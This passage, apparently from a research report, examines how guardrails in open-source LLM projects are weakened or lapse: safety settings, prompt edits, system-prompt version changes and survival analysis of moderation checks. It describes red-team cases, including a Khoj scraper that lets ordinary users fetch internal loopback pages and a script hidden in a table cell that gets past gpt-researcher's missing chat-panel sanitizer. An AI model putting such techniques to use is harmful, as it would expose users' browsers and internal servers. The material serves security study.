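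Some projects that set `BLOCK_NONE` may be taking extra care by adding their own filter. Google describes `BLOCK_NONE` as a way for developers to apply their own content guidelines, whereas its `OFF` setting returns no safety metadata. A reviewer would have to read the surrounding code to find out whether a project has its own filter.

Copying also affects the count. About 10% of the agent configuration files examined in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* are exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories. If one popular template turned a guardrail off, a search would find that setting many times, although most people who copied the template may never have thought about it.

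A useful count would also have to record the model, the program version and the date for each project, because the effect of a setting depends on them.

### One setting for every user in Khoj

Leaving a feature off by default can itself be a guardrail, and turning it on can expose more people than the administrator intended. Khoj is an open-source personal assistant. One of its tools for reading web pages, the direct scraper, also fetches internal addresses, including loopback addresses, which point back to the server itself. These addresses may lead to pages the public can't reach, such as a control panel with no password.

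The commit that contains the feature warns that it must stay off unless the server has only one user. But the program doesn't enforce this. Once an administrator turns the scraper on, Khoj uses it in every user's chat. In simplified form:

```
# one switch for the whole server
if server.direct_scraper_on:
    page = fetch(url)

# narrower: a permission for each user and a list of safe hosts
if user.may_use_scraper and host(url) in ALLOWED:
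    page = fetch(url)
```

Weng and colleagues tested this with an account that had no special privileges and fetched a loopback page in an ordinary chat, without having to trick the model. The scraper worked as designed, but for users who should not have had this access.

This case is an odd inclusion because the study otherwise excluded defects that need a non-default setting. An operator who leaves the scraper off is safe, but the warning about it is in a commit message, which an administrator who changes settings through a web page is unlikely to see.

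### How developers change prompts

Developers also change guardrails by editing prompts. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced prompt edits in the histories of open-source Python projects. They started from an existing collection of 61,448 prompts and removed fragments, prompts in other languages and prompts with fewer than 15 words. They kept projects with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of development, which left 1,568. They then compared each version of a file with the next, up to 1 August 2024, and found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 projects.

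Additions made up 30% of the edits, changes of meaning 25%, rewording 17% and removals 9%. The study has no category for safety instructions. Most would fall under "considerations", which covers instructions and constraints that guide how the model does its task, such as "write at least three paragraphs". Of the 569 edits to considerations, about 291 were additions and 75 were removals. Prompts therefore seem to gain rules much faster than they lose them, but this may not be true of safety rules.

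Commit messages rarely explain these edits. Only 204 of 931 (21.9%) mention a change to a prompt, and 142 of those are as vague as "Update prompts". The other 62 (under 7% of the total) describe what changed or why. The researchers used a language model to find the 204 messages, so they may have missed a few.

The 62 specific messages were sorted into seven kinds, none of them about safety. One message reads "Fix typo in moderator prompt", but the moderator could be a filter for harmful text or the chair of a simulated debate. To find out when a project weakened a safety instruction, a reader has to compare versions of the prompts themselves.

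Tests rarely help either. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to check whether documented prompt changes in 101 projects had the intended effect, but only seven of the projects had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could run. In the other 94, a developer could probably delete a safety rule without any test failing.

Edits can also weaken a rule by contradicting it. The researchers confirmed 15 changes that made a prompt inconsistent. One of these prompts included an instruction to write chapters of "a meaningful length" and a later one to "Keep it short!" A developer could weaken a safety rule the same way by adding "always give the customer what they ask for" below a ban on revealing drivers' addresses.

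These numbers predate most current coding agents. In a test of the categories, the two coders' labels overlapped by only 65% on average, so small differences between categories don't mean much. Newer data covers the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, 58% of agent configuration files had only one commit, so nobody had revised them since adding them. Many of these files were new, but even after an adjustment for age, the configuration files changed less often than workflow files in the same projects, at 0.4 commits a month compared with 0.6.

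Commit counts don't show whether an unchanged instruction file is still adequate or has been forgotten. *Aletheia* (2026) mentions GHAgentFiles, a dataset of large-scale histories of such files. Researchers could use them to find out when developers add or remove safety rules.

### How much text changes between versions?

The study of 407 system prompts measured change in commercial products. Patsakis and colleagues compared each version of a prompt with the next and added together the number of words added and removed, so a replaced word counts twice.

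| Series of prompts | Words added plus removed, average per release |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, published by Anthropic | 1,319 |
| Claude Opus, published by Anthropic | 1,424 |
| Claude, leaked | 15,049 |
| ChatGPT, leaked | 9,632 |
| Grok, leaked | 1,940 |

The published Sonnet prompt grew by an average of 362 words per release, with 1,319 words added or removed. This implies that Anthropic added about 840 words and removed about 480 each time. Those changes are large for prompts that now run to about 3,000 words, so a safety instruction may well be worded differently in the next release.

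The leaked Claude prompts changed more than ten times as much as the published ones. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the published prompt grew by 859 words and the leaked one by 6,987. Anthropic may have added thousands of words about tools, which the published prompts leave out, but the leaked 4.7 prompt may also be a more complete copy than the leaked 4.6 prompt. Patsakis and colleagues therefore warn against reading a series of leaks as the history of a product.

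Word counts also can't show whether a rule became weaker. Changing "never share an address" to "rarely share an address" changes one word, while moving a long list of tools can change thousands without affecting safety.

### A fix that missed one route

A new check may cover only some of the places that need it. The research agent gpt-researcher shows model-written text in a browser. If that text contains a script, the browser may run it with the user's access to the page, a common web vulnerability called cross-site scripting.

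The developers had already fixed this problem in two parts of the display by adding a sanitizer, which removes scripts from text. They missed the chat panel:

```
first_view.innerHTML  = sanitize(render(text))
second_view.innerHTML = sanitize(render(text))
chat_panel.innerHTML  = render(text)            # no sanitizer
```

Weng and colleagues mostly failed when they asked the model to repeat a script, but when they put the same script in one cell of an ordinary table, it ran in a real browser in all five attempts. The original fix would have covered the chat panel too if all three parts had shared one display function with the sanitizer inside it.

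Taken alone, the commit history shows a security fix that added a sanitizer and no later commit that removed it.

### How long does a check last?

Commit histories can show how long developers keep a check. Suppose a team wants to know how many moderation checks survive for two years. The command below lists the commits that changed how many times a piece of text appears in a project:

```
git log -S "moderations.create"
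```

Git lists the newest commits first, so the last one listed usually shows when the check was added, and the ones above it may show when it was removed. Someone still has to read the commits, because moving the check to another file or into a helper function also deletes the original line. The team must also decide what counts as the end of a check. Deleting the call clearly does, and it would make sense to count commits that ignore the verdict or turn the check off by default as well, but to record these separately.

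Many checks will still exist when the study ends, and some projects will disappear or stop publishing their code. The team will know only the minimum time those checks lasted. Statisticians call such records censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each record for as long as it lasts. For each period, it calculates the share of checks still under observation that survived, then multiplies these shares together.

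Suppose the team follows ten checks. Developers remove two in the first year, and one project's record ends at the end of that year with its check still in place. That leaves seven checks, and developers remove one of them in the second year.

| | Checks followed | Removed | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Year two | 7 | 1 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

```
survival after two years = 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69
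```

The estimated survival rate is about 69%. Dividing the six checks known to have survived by the original ten would give 60%, but that would count the check with the missing record as removed. Because there are only ten checks, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 89%.

The choice of projects matters even more. If the team searched only today's code, it would find the checks that survived and none of the three that developers removed, so the survival rate would appear to be 100%. The team also has to search old versions, including those of abandoned projects. Some companies develop in private and publish only occasional snapshots, so the team can't tell exactly when each change was made.

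Removing a check doesn't always reduce protection, because developers may replace a keyword list with a guard model or start using a provider's filter. Protection can also fall while a check stays in the code for years, if the project adds new routes that bypass it. For each check, the team should therefore record any replacement and which routes the check covered at the start and at the end.

No published study seems to have measured the survival of moderation code in this way. Tafreshipour and colleagues counted removals from prompts but didn't report how long the removed instructions had lasted. Many checks are also too new for a two-year estimate. LibreChat's filter for secrets, for example, entered the main code on 10 June 2026, so its record covered less than six months by early December.
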